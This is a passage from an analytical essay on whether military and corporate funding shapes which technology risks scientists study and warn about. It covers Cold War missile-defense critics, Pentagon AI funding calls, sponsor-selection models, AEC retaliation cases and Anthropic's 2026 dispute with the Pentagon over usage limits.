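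The program's chief scientist said the pledge would have no impact, because most signers worked in fields the program did not need. A spokesman added that in the first months of 1986 universities had sent 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research, ten times as many as the office could fund. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who helped write the pledge, admitted that many people were still willing to do the work.

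The government spent $22 billion on the program over eight years, according to Finn and DuPont, and never built the shield. The pledge's role in that outcome is hard to determine because the program was expensive and technically difficult, a 1987 American Physical Society study of beam weapons was very critical, and the Cold War ended. The organizers did get thousands of scientists to state their doubts publicly when officials were presenting scientists as enthusiastic.

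### What refusal costs

Critics who refuse a sponsor's money may lose access to information, but in these cases that mattered less than one might expect. CPSR worked from DARPA's published plan and a public Senate report on false alarms. Although Parnas had a security clearance, he argued from general properties of software that any expert could check. Dyson's group, by contrast, had needed to see the secret war games it criticized. Access matters more when a program's flaws lie only in secret details than when the program is flawed in principle.

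Outsiders may also have trouble being heard. Hairston (1986), in *The Price of Truth and Beauty*, gave the example of research on nuclear winter, the idea that smoke from burning cities could cool the planet. The military at first discounted the findings because some of the scientists were known supporters of arms control. It began to take them seriously only after a Pentagon-funded study reached the same result. Hairston concluded that critics might have more influence over missile defense if they did the research themselves. But the example also supports refusing the money, since outsiders raised the danger first.

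When one institution refuses the money, another will often take it. Bridger describes this happening after the Vietnam War protests, when some leading universities were backing away from military research. The president of Northeastern University in Boston sought the work, and the university's research contracts grew considerably. He also told companies such as Dow Chemical and Westinghouse that they could avoid "extremist attitudes" by hiring Northeastern's students. Refusal can therefore strengthen a selection effect, and the sponsor may hear fewer doubts from the people it pays.

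The organizers of the pledge had a partial answer, because they never expected to leave the program short of scientists. APS's *Interface with the Public* observes that physicists who only wanted to avoid the money could have done so silently. The pledge was a message to Congress and the public, and it could succeed even if others filled every vacancy. But this defense doesn't cover researchers who quietly decline to apply for a grant, because they make room for someone else without warning anyone.

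Parnas also complicates the outside critics' case, because their best-known example was an insider. He had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had accepted a place on the panel. He objected to one program rather than to military work in general. His experience made him harder to dismiss, and being an insider let him see his colleagues' excitement about the money firsthand. People who favor inside advisers can fairly credit his warning partly to his position.

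But he warned the public by leaving, and he could leave because he was a professor with other work. The signers who took other military grants were in a similar position. It may be enough for critics to be able to do without a sponsor's money for the program they are criticizing, even if they take its money for other work.

Insiders also criticized missile defense. Garwin and Drell of JASON testified against its technologies before Congress. In 1987, a Pentagon advisory board and a study from the Livermore weapons laboratory, a major contractor for the program, both found the technologies vulnerable. People paid by the sponsor can therefore voice such concerns too, but the evidence suggests that outsiders spoke earlier and were readier to say that the government should not build the system at all.

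Finally, critics who refuse military money still need funding. CPSR had 3,100 members at its peak in 1988–89, but by then its foundation grants had run out and it could barely pay its staff. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group funded by technology entrepreneurs, gave it $275,000 for work on civil liberties online. Finn and DuPont found that CPSR's usual subjects almost disappeared from the next issue of its newsletter. The grant was not the only cause, since the Cold War was ending and members' interests were changing anyway. But it seems to have influenced the agenda of a group whose founders had not wanted military sponsors to set the direction of computing.

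### Refusing military AI money today

For years after the Cold War, few American academics argued about military funding. The Nation, a left-wing magazine that wanted a debate, surveyed Pentagon programs on campus in 2022 and found no serious discussion of whether universities should host them. In 2024 Inside Higher Ed asked several universities about their military AI work, and some did not respond. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, told the publication that the Vietnam War had felt personal to students because the government could draft them. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, defended the work, saying that critics overlook the Pentagon's health and business research and that she would rather have a missile that is better at hitting its intended target.

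The argument has since revived, partly because European governments are spending more on defense. Some German universities have "civil clauses," which commit them to research for peaceful purposes. In 2025 Thomas Hofmann, the president of the Technical University of Munich, argued in *Der Spiegel* that universities must stop hiding behind these clauses. *Quantum scientists for disarmament*, a manifesto from January 2026, cites his article and disputes over the Italian arms company Leonardo's role in academic research.

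In April 2026, at a workshop of one of the main AI conferences, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argued that AI researchers should refuse military money. They recommend civilian government grants, foundations they consider trustworthy and companies with an ethical mission instead, but accept that some researchers have no alternative. They worry mostly about how AI will be used, whereas CPSR mainly warned that the machines would fail.

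The clearest results have come from employees of technology companies. In 2018 thousands of Google workers objected to Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone video for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew it. Microsoft decided to reduce its ties with the Israeli military after journalists reported that the company was storing surveillance data on Palestinians, and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia give a workers' campaign some of the credit. These workers were criticizing the companies that paid their salaries, so they were not strictly outside critics.

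Such results may not last, or the work may only move elsewhere. By July 2025 Google was building AI agents for the Pentagon. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models, while OpenAI accepted a deal, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) confirms that some AI companies avoid Pentagon work for ethical reasons, but notes that little research beyond individual cases examines how much this matters.

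There is even less evidence about academics. Some are known to have refused military money, such as Nourbakhsh at Carnegie Mellon, but nobody seems to have measured whether refusals have changed what the Pentagon funds or led to warnings that would otherwise have gone unheard. Counting military-funded papers would be a start. In *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*, Cook (2021) reviewed five years of papers from two conferences on AI and games and found 28 with military funding or military co-authors, 15 of them from the latest year. He thought the true number was probably higher, because most papers did not list their funders.

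## Does funding change which AI risks are studied?

Counting papers by funder, as Cook did for AI in games, shows who took military money but not whether it changed what they studied. To judge that, it helps to look first at what the sponsor asked for. In the 1960s, an ARPA grant could start with a conversation on a train, which left little record of what officials wanted. The Pentagon now posts solicitations in a public database, so AI is a better test than physics was of whether military money changes the questions scientists ask, which Forman and Kevles disagreed about.

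### What the Pentagon asked for

Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 calls for proposals from across the US government and kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon. They then kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. The Word files they dropped were mostly templates and instructions.

They used software to decide which of these documents to read closely. A search index let them look for particular words and filter by agency and date. A second program identified programs that the Pentagon reissues regularly by grouping titles that differed by only a few characters, often just the year. A third, a topic model, sorted passages into 40 themes by which words tend to appear together.

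They then read the calls from three recurring programs, which the Pentagon classes as basic research. The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) mostly covers science and engineering, the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship supports individual professors, and the Minerva Research Initiative supports social science. They also searched for "AI" in DARPA's calls, found 101 results from 2010 to 2023, and discussed some that described battlefield uses.

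This was a close reading of selected documents. The researchers call it "indicative" and do not report what share of the calls mentioned any particular risk. They are open critics of American militarism, and a more sympathetic reader might have chosen other passages, but they quote the Pentagon directly.

### "One small problem"

They most often noticed a pattern they call "one small problem," in which officials praise an approach, name a limitation that keeps it from working in realistic conditions, and offer money to remove it. In a 2011 funding call, officials wrote that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, described "emotionless geniuses" better than it described average people. In a 2021 call, they credited reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but doubted that it would help with "problems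 of practical interest."

Widder and colleagues believe this pattern sustains funding, because it makes past spending look wise and always leaves a reason to spend more. That may be true, but a medical charity's call for proposals would probably follow the same pattern. The kind of problem officials named is more revealing. In these examples, they worried that a method would fail at its task, never that it would work and hurt people.

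The Pentagon's early funding calls on deep learning are the best evidence that a military sponsor will raise a reliability risk itself. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is the technique behind today's leading AI systems, and by 2017 it was already very popular among AI researchers. But in calls from 2017 and 2018, Pentagon officials wrote of its "crippling fragility" and implied that it needed too much data to be "physically viable" for controlling military systems. Several calls barred applicants from using deep learning at all.

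A researcher who shared these doubts had no reason to hide them from the Pentagon. If anything, the calls rewarded people for seeking alternatives to a fashionable technique. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that military money discourages all bad news about AI. But the Pentagon was not consistent, since another 2017 call suggested using deep learning to analyze networks.

The tone changed around 2020. In a MURI call that year, officials acknowledged that small changes in operating conditions could easily defeat deep learning, but they treated machine learning as a proven success and cited self-driving cars, which were still in trials. In the next year's call, they predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within 10 years, while admitting that deep learning offered few guarantees about its behavior. Widder and colleagues object that the call gave no evidence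 for this prediction, but the prediction now looks cautious, if anything.

In 2018 officials cited deep learning's flaws as a reason to keep it out of military systems, but by 2021 they were citing the same flaws as a reason to pay for more research on it. A researcher who believed the flaws could not be fixed would probably have found the earlier calls much more welcoming.

The calls also show academics and officials influencing each other. New techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after academics had made them popular, which is roughly what Kevles would expect. But officials also changed topics for their own reasons. In 2016 the neuroscience section of the Vannevar Bush call covered soldiers' lack of sleep and brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injury. In later years the interfaces were for connecting soldiers to AI systems, and officials mainly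 wanted brain research as a source of ideas for AI. This was an agenda effect, because a neuroscientist who wanted to study recovery from brain injury would have had to look elsewhere for money even though nobody had criticized the work.

### Surveillance, surprises and trust

DARPA's calls were more explicit about how the research would be used. In 2010 the agency announced Mind's Eye, a program to put a "smart camera" on unmanned ground vehicles. The camera would recognize actions such as a person leaving a building, learn what was normal for a place, and send a text message when something unusual happened. In 2022 DARPA asked for software to help analysts with "pattern of life" analysis, which means learning people's routines to spot departures from them. DARPA was offering to pay for much the same ability that worried the hypothetical computer scientist at the beginning, who feared that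 her software could follow everyone in a city.

Other DARPA calls dealt with the danger that machines will meet something unexpected, which the microworlds of early AI tended to hide. A 2019 program concerned "open-world novelty," and one from 2021 sought machine learning that would let vehicles, ships and drone swarms respond to "events not predicted at design time." In 2022 the agency asked for ways to make autonomous systems more trustworthy. Officials wrote that trust was "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy," which they expected to speed up operations and keep soldiers farther from danger. They wanted trustworthy systems so that the military could use more of them, and a researcher who thought it should use fewer would have had trouble fitting the call.

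In 2024, after the period the study covers, DARPA started a program called ASIMOV to measure how ethically difficult a military task would be for an autonomous system and how ready the system was to do it. This is an exception to the general pattern, since a military sponsor paid for research on use risk. But the program measures machines against the military's own values and does not address whether the military should have the machines.

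### The responsible AI office

The Pentagon also has an internal program for using AI ethically, an approach it calls Responsible AI. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the program's progress in *Artificial Intelligence*. According to the report, the Pentagon set out 64 lines of effort in 2022 to put its ethical principles for AI into practice. Officials hoped the program would build trust in AI and so speed up adoption, much as DARPA did.

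The work has gone slowly. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GAO found 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible had filled only three of its 10 positions as of February. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said this was because the division had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

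GAO also surveyed officials from 10 AI projects, including tools to identify targets and process surveillance. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Responsible AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

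The Pentagon had made some progress, completing more than half of the 64 efforts, and most of the 10 projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample, since the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to clarify responsibilities and deal with the staff shortage. But NPR quotes GAO's finding that the Pentagon was "unlikely to fill vacant positions," and the Pentagon had not made the recommended changes by October 22.

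In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon changed its definition of Responsible AI to include the demand that Anthropic resisted, for models without usage limits. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said that month that the national security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." He was talking about the speed of military projects and may not have had loss of control in mind, but the remark suggests that officials would not welcome a warning if the remedy was delay.

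The Responsible AI division oversees how the military builds and uses AI, but it is not a major funder of academic research. Its vacancies are therefore evidence of the Pentagon's priorities, not of what professors study. A researcher who hopes to interest the Pentagon in use risk may still notice that the division, the most obvious office to approach, has three employees.

### What the calls leave out

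Solicitations show what a sponsor asked for, but not what researchers left out. Widder and colleagues did not study which proposals won. A solicitation would not show whether an applicant promised better target recognition and then spent part of the grant on privacy, or dropped a paragraph about surveillance before submitting. The database covers grants, so the study may have missed work that the Pentagon buys only through contracts.

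Their acknowledgments are slight evidence against self-censorship. The three thank Carnegie Mellon, with evident irony, for the "enthusiastic institutional support for the military" that inspired the paper. One of them, Sireesh Gururaja, also thanks the military for partly funding his work, though not this project. So he signed a paper that condemned the effects of military funding while partly depending on it. We can't tell from one example how many others would have done the same.

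### How DARPA changed language research

One can also look for an agenda effect by asking researchers what changed. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. DARPA had long been an important sponsor of the field.

Senior researchers remembered a time of "patient money," when DARPA required no deliverables. Laboratories built small demonstrations and judged them largely by whether they did something no machine had done before. Later DARPA wanted scores, and researchers would run the same measurements every year. One interviewee credited the change to Anthony Tether, who became the agency's director in 2001, and summed up his approach as "show me the metrics."

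Other interviewees credited two DARPA program managers, and a tribute to one of them discusses a shift in the agency's priorities as early as the mid-1980s. Changes in the field also contributed. It was growing too large for everyone to know everyone else, and researchers from statistics and machine learning brought their own habits of measurement. Language researchers had been competing on one widely used dataset since 1993, eight years before Tether took over.

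The interviewees disagreed about whether the change helped. Some regretted that ideas lost their funding if they did not score well right away, and they blamed this for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. If they are right, the sponsor's yearly tests delayed the technique that current AI depends on. Others said that shared tests brought people together and exposed elegant methods that did not work.

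Gururaja and colleagues did not ask how metrics affected research on risk, but we can guess. A researcher can count how often a speech recognizer gets a word wrong and report a lower error rate the next year, but there is no obvious way to score progress on Weizenbaum's worry about mass wiretapping. A sponsor that pays for yearly improvement will therefore tend to fund research on how reliable systems are over research on how they are used, even if none of its officials minds criticism.

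Researchers can also keep pursuing benchmark scores after a sponsor stops demanding them. Interviewees said that better benchmark scores are now the only results that reviewers accept without further justification. One complained that the field "knows remarkably little about people." Even a young researcher who has never applied to DARPA may therefore learn to prefer questions that can be answered with a score.

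The interviews also suggest that researchers may study risks for reasons that have little to do with sponsors. After a new method succeeds, researchers first apply it as widely as they can. When the easy gains run out, they study its flaws, such as bias or the difficulty of explaining its output. A rise in papers about AI's weaknesses may therefore mean only that the field has reached this stage.

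The study interviewed only people with at least three publications in the field, so it mostly misses those who left early. Some of them may have left because nobody would fund what they wanted to study.

### How a field can change when nobody does

Suppose that one sponsor funds 100 research groups, of which 50 study use risk and 50 study reliability risk, and that none has another source of funding. Each time the grants end, the sponsor renews 40% of those for use risk and 80% of those for reliability risk.

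| | Groups studying use risk | Groups studying reliability risk | Share studying use risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| After two rounds | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| After three rounds | about 3 | about 26 | 11% |

The ratio of use groups to reliability groups halves in every round, because 40% is half of 80%. If each grant lasts three years, the use groups' share falls from 50% to 11% in nine years, even though nobody has changed their mind or hidden anything. If surveyed, the remaining groups would all truthfully say that the sponsor had never influenced them.

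The long-run share of groups studying use risk depends on which topics new groups take up. If new groups replace all the lost ones and divide evenly between the two topics, the share settles at 25%. If they train with the surviving groups and adopt their topics, it keeps falling toward zero.

These renewal rates are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones for research on different kinds of AI risk. A difference in rates would not prove bias, since the proposals on one topic might be worse. But the example shows that a moderate preference can have a large effect if it lasts long enough.

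*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a real case from medicine. Many doctors expected drugs for irregular heartbeats to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could also make irregular heartbeats worse. His group tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle checked only whether a drug made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks.

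Drug companies funded the quicker method. When Winkle found a possible deadly side effect and began more rigorous studies, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth did not change his views. He published a great deal and chaired a company-organized conference on how regulators should judge the drugs. Regular heartbeats gradually became the standard measure, even for researchers without company money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

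If Winkle lost his contracts because of his finding, that was suppression. But Morganroth had preferred the quicker method before the companies hired him, so they did not have to corrupt him. Some company-funded researchers even helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

To check that selection could do this without anyone being corrupted, Holman and Bruner built a computer model with 20 simulated scientists. The scientists compare a drug that works 45% of the time with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. The model runs in rounds:

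1. Each scientist tests whichever option they currently think is better. They then revise their beliefs using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence. They use their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
2. Scientists have different methods, so the same drug looks better in some laboratories than in others. For each scientist, the model draws the drug's apparent success rate from a bell curve centered on its true rate of 45%, and does the same for no treatment. A wider curve means more diverse methods.
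3. A company funds any scientist whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. With a margin of three percentage points, it funds those who would see the drug succeed more than 48% of the time. Scientists normally run between 50 and 100 trials a round, and the money pays for extra ones, such as 20 or 100.
4. In each round there is a 2% chance that a scientist leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer copies the methods of an existing scientist, and someone who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be copied.

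The simulated scientists' behavior did not depend on who funded them, but company money still made the group less likely to settle on the right answer, and more money reduced the chance further. The effect disappeared when all the scientists used the same methods, because the company then had no competing methods to choose between.

Holman and Bruner also added a civilian funder to their model, based on agencies such as the NSF. When it supported the most productive scientists, it made the bias worse, because company money had helped some of them become productive. The scientists did better as a group when the civilian funder ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. If this carries over to AI, civilian money does not necessarily offset military money. NSF reviewers who favor researchers with many publications may be favoring those whose earlier Pentagon grants helped them publish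 more.

In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (2023), Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that the company in this model knows in advance what each scientist's methods will show, which no real sponsor does. Their version has 100 scientists and a company that starts out knowing nothing. The company learns only from the scientists it funds and becomes more likely to renew those whose results it likes. The bias still appears, and when methods are very diverse, the company can push the group to the wrong conclusion.

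The company chose at random half the time, and the researchers write that a company that never experimented this way would fail to exploit the scientists. They found that a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the bias, and they suggest that agencies consider a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. They doubt that a civilian funder could ignore company-funded work, because scientists do not disclose their funding reliably enough.

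Both models are about rival methods for answering one question, while sponsors of AI research mostly choose between topics. The models' assumption that newcomers copy productive scientists probably applies to topics too, since students often work on what their adviser has money for. A more important difference is which results benefit the sponsor. A drug company profits, at least for a while, when a test misses a danger, but a military that buys an unreliable weapon may lose a battle. The Pentagon could therefore fund more research on some failures than a neutral sponsor would.

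### The price of moving a scientist

A sponsor could also pay researchers to change topics. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much this costs in medicine in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). Myers studied how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, offered money for particular topics. According to ACSH's summary of the research, *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, Myers used data from 2002 to 2009 and compared the wording of scientists' earlier abstracts with that of each call for applications. Scientists mostly applied when a call was close to their existing work.

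The best-known figure comes from an earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which Myers describes as "a qualitatively small difference," took four times as much money, or about $1 million more a year. In the abstract of the published version, Myers gives no figure and writes only that a small change requires a substantial amount of funding.

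If AI researchers are anything like this, a sponsor would have to pay a lot to get someone who studies the harms of surveillance to work on improving target recognition instead. Funding someone who already works on target recognition would cost less, so sponsors have more reason to select researchers who already do the work they want. The difficulty of switching also hurts researchers whose grants end, because they cannot easily move to a topic with more money.

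Myers also found that more productive scientists may pursue the targeted grants, which could more than make up for the extra cost to the agency. If so, a call for proposals can also attract the scientists whom students are most likely to copy.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, an essay for a general audience, Myers (2019) wrote that virtually no funds from any major agency explicitly pay scientists to change research direction. Myers worries that many may therefore choose "funding-friendly but socially inefficient ideas." A computer scientist who noticed a new danger outside her specialty would have to pay for the move with money meant for something else.

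The $1 million figure should not be applied to AI, because a medical laboratory may have to replace equipment and staff to change topics, while many AI researchers can use the same computers. Some of the language researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said shared software had cut the time a new student needs to get started from six months to a few weeks. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a language model Google had released three years earlier. Those researchers changed methods quickly without each being offered an extra $1 million.

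A researcher might find it harder to move from reliability to use risk than to adopt a new model. She might have to learn some law or social science, and might need military data that she cannot get. Interviewees also described popular software as a kind of hidden funding, because it makes research that fits the tools easier and other research harder by comparison. Switching between technical topics is probably easier in AI than in medicine, but switching to questions about how governments use the technology may not be.

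Myers also studied scientists who were offered funding. A medical researcher who ignored a special call could still apply for an ordinary NIH grant, but a researcher who loses a main sponsor must find new money or stop. The small response to NIH calls therefore does not show that computer scientists would respond as little if the Pentagon lost interest in their subject.

### Reliability, use and loss of control

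Military money has very likely increased research on reliability risk. Pentagon officials raised deep learning's fragility themselves, and they kept funding work on it after they became enthusiastic about the technique. If the funding distorts this research, it probably does so by favoring some remedies over others. Since about 2020, the funding calls discussed by Widder and colleagues have described unreliability as a problem that the next grant might solve, which makes it harder to argue that the military should wait.

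Funding more plausibly affects whether researchers study use risk. DARPA's calls treated surveillance as a goal, and yearly metrics favor problems on which progress can be scored. But nobody has compared how often similar researchers with and without Pentagon grants study the harms of surveillance. Pentagon funding also cannot be the whole explanation if researchers with other sponsors neglect these harms too. Gururaja and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Abeba Birhane and others, which found that the most cited papers at machine-learning conferences tend to avoid discussing negative consequences.

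The evidence is thinnest on loss-of-control risk. The calls about unexpected events and trustworthy autonomy cover part of the problem, since a machine that behaves predictably is easier to correct. None of the calls that Widder and colleagues discuss is about an AI system that pursues its own goals, but they were not looking for such calls, and their documents end in 2023. By then the idea was no longer unusual among researchers. In a 2022 survey that Gururaja and colleagues cite, many language researchers feared that AI could lead to a catastrophe this century. Military funding had not stopped them from holding that view or reporting it in a survey, though doing so is much safer than telling a sponsor to stop.

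## Do sponsors punish unwelcome warnings?

People who favor inside advisers expect officials to tolerate unwelcome warnings from someone they trust, while people who favor outside critics expect officials to cut that person off. Nixon's abolition of his science committee and the Pentagon's attempts to drop JASON fit either view, because officials had other possible motives each time.

To show that a sponsor punished a warning, someone has to establish that the sponsor knew about it, harmed the person who gave it, and would not have done so without the warning. The last part is usually the hardest to prove.

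### Radiation estimates at Livermore

The AEC built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1963 it asked John Gofman, a physician and chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, to set up a program at its Livermore laboratory to study how radiation affects people. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led one of the program's groups.

Gofman and Tamplin's trouble began in 1969, when the physicist Ernest Sternglass argued that fallout from weapons tests had killed about 400,000 American infants. Tamplin reviewed the argument and found the number far too high, but he thought fallout might have caused as many as 4,000 deaths. AEC officials welcomed the rebuttal and urged him to publish it without his own estimate, which they thought belonged in a more specialized journal. Tamplin refused, and Gofman backed him.

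That October, Gofman and Tamplin estimated what would happen if everyone in the United States received the 170 millirem of radiation a year that federal guidelines allowed the average American from sources other than nature and medicine. Over 30 years, that would add up to about 5 rem. They assumed that harm rises in proportion to dose, even at low doses, and that each rem raises the cancer rate by about 1%. The full dose would then raise the rate by 5%, adding 16,000 deaths a year to the country's roughly 320,000 cancer deaths. By early 1970 they had doubled the assumed effect of each rem, which raised the estimate to 32,000 additional deaths a year. They wanted the government to cut the limit to a tenth of its level or less.

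AEC officials replied that nuclear plants exposed the public to a tiny fraction of the limit and would never bring average exposure close to it. They were right, so the deaths were hypothetical. But their reply was a weaker defense of the limit itself, because an industry that did not need such a high limit could have accepted a lower one.

Over the following months, Livermore took away most of Tamplin's staff of about a dozen. Gofman said the laboratory had crossed out much of a talk Tamplin planned to give. The AEC later withdrew its support, about $250,000 a year, for Gofman's research on chromosomes and cancer. Gofman said he asked the National Cancer Institute to take over the project and it declined. He left Livermore in 1973, and Tamplin went to work for an environmental group. Laboratory managers denied any retaliation and said that money was short and other work had higher priority.

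In November 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the same dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin's first figure was slightly above the top of that range, and their second was about five times the committee's best estimate. But the committee also assumed that harm rises in proportion to dose, and it called the existing limit "unnecessarily high." By then the AEC had proposed holding releases from power plants to about a hundredth of what its rules allowed, partly because of the controversy and partly because states such as Minnesota wanted stricter limits.

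So the two scientists probably exaggerated the danger but were right about the limit. Their exaggeration does little to excuse the AEC, because Tamplin lost his staff well before the academy's committee reported. The clearest evidence of suppression is the officials' attempt to keep his 4,000 figure out of a widely read article. The cuts look like punishment, though that conclusion depends more on their timing. Both men kept speaking out, testifying before Congress and writing a popular book against nuclear power, so the public heard their warning repeatedly. It is much harder to find out what lesson their colleagues at Livermore drew from how they were treated.

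### The reactor cooling hearings

A second dispute at the AEC concerned the reliability of emergency cooling systems. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the water escapes but the fuel keeps producing heat, so an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In late 1970, engineers at the AEC's test site in Idaho tried this on a small model with an electrically heated core, and most of the emergency water flowed out through the break. AEC officials considered the model too small to show how a real reactor would behave. In June 1971 they issued interim safety rules that relied heavily on computer calculations.

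Henry Kendall, the JASON member who had helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, challenged the rules with his colleague Daniel Ford. The AEC agreed to a public hearing, which opened in Bethesda, Maryland, in January 1972. It met on about 125 days over the next year and a half, and the critics' lawyer could cross-examine AEC staff and contractors.

The staff shared many of the critics' doubts. Before the AEC issued the interim rules, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of its regulatory staff had warned their superiors that the performance of the cooling system "cannot be defined with sufficient assurance" to justify licensing plants. Engineers from the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory testified that they were not confident in the calculations either. J. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, said he believed the AEC's reactor development office was censoring his reports.

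These people had put their doubts in memos and reports, so they had not censored themselves, at least not with their superiors. The AEC had kept those doubts from the public. Without the hearing, a historian who read only what the AEC published in 1971 might have concluded that its experts agreed.

The AEC's reaction also counts against the idea that sponsors welcome news about reliability. A sponsor will want to know about a fault it can repair cheaply. But by 1972 utilities had ordered dozens of large reactors, and admitting that nobody could be sure the emergency cooling would work might have delayed them all. For officials who also had to promote nuclear power, this warning was about as unwelcome as a warning about use would have been.

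Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, told the AEC's chairman in early 1972 that he distrusted elaborate calculations nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. He lost his job at the end of 1973. In his memoir, he recalled that Chet Holifield, a congressman and one of the AEC's strongest supporters, had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy." The remark is unusually direct evidence of motive, but it is Weinberg's own recollection, and he had also argued with officials in Washington about which type of reactor to develop.

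In December 1973 the AEC tightened its rules. Among other changes, it lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. When engineers tested emergency cooling on a small working reactor in the late 1970s, it performed better than the calculations had predicted. The doubters had still been right that, before the tests, nobody knew whether the system would work.

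### The Astin affair

Retaliation can also fail. In 1953 Allen Astin directed the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory that tested materials and products. The bureau had found that AD-X2, a powder that supposedly extended the life of car batteries, did nothing useful. The powder's manufacturer complained to Congress and to the new Eisenhower administration. In March, Sinclair Weeks, the secretary of commerce and Astin's superior, asked Astin to resign.

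Weeks had some evidence that the powder worked. Many customers swore by it, and tests at MIT for a Senate committee had seemed to favor it. He told senators that the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" because it ignored the judgment of the marketplace. But he acted before any other scientists had reviewed the bureau's tests.

Scientific societies protested, and newspapers reported that hundreds of the bureau's scientists were ready to quit. In April Weeks let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences investigated, and in August he reinstated him permanently. The academy's committee later found that the bureau had tested the powder well and that the powder had no merit. Astin ran the bureau until 1969.

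Astin had several advantages that Tamplin lacked. Anyone with batteries and a laboratory could repeat his tests, whereas Tamplin's estimates concerned cancers from a hypothetical dose, which could not be counted. The government also needed Astin's staff, since the armed forces were paying for most of the bureau's work. And Weeks had dismissed him openly, which gave other scientists something definite to oppose, while it would have been harder to organize a protest over a group that lost its staff a few people at a time.

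Astin's case is also less relevant to dangerous technology than the other two. It concerned a useless battery powder, which is a consumer protection issue, and other scientists risked little with their own sponsors by defending him.

### Anthropic refuses two uses

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began as a contract negotiation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its new GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

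Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, which is a reliability risk. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still do harm, which is a use risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

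Pentagon officials thought the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses its tools. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly rely on that. Officials also worried that a company with strong views about the military's work might build those views into future versions of Claude.

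On February 24, 2026, Secretary Hegseth met Amodei. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

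Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

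### The California rulings and the D.C. Circuit

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and each sends challenges to a different court. So Anthropic sued twice on March 9, once in California and once in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

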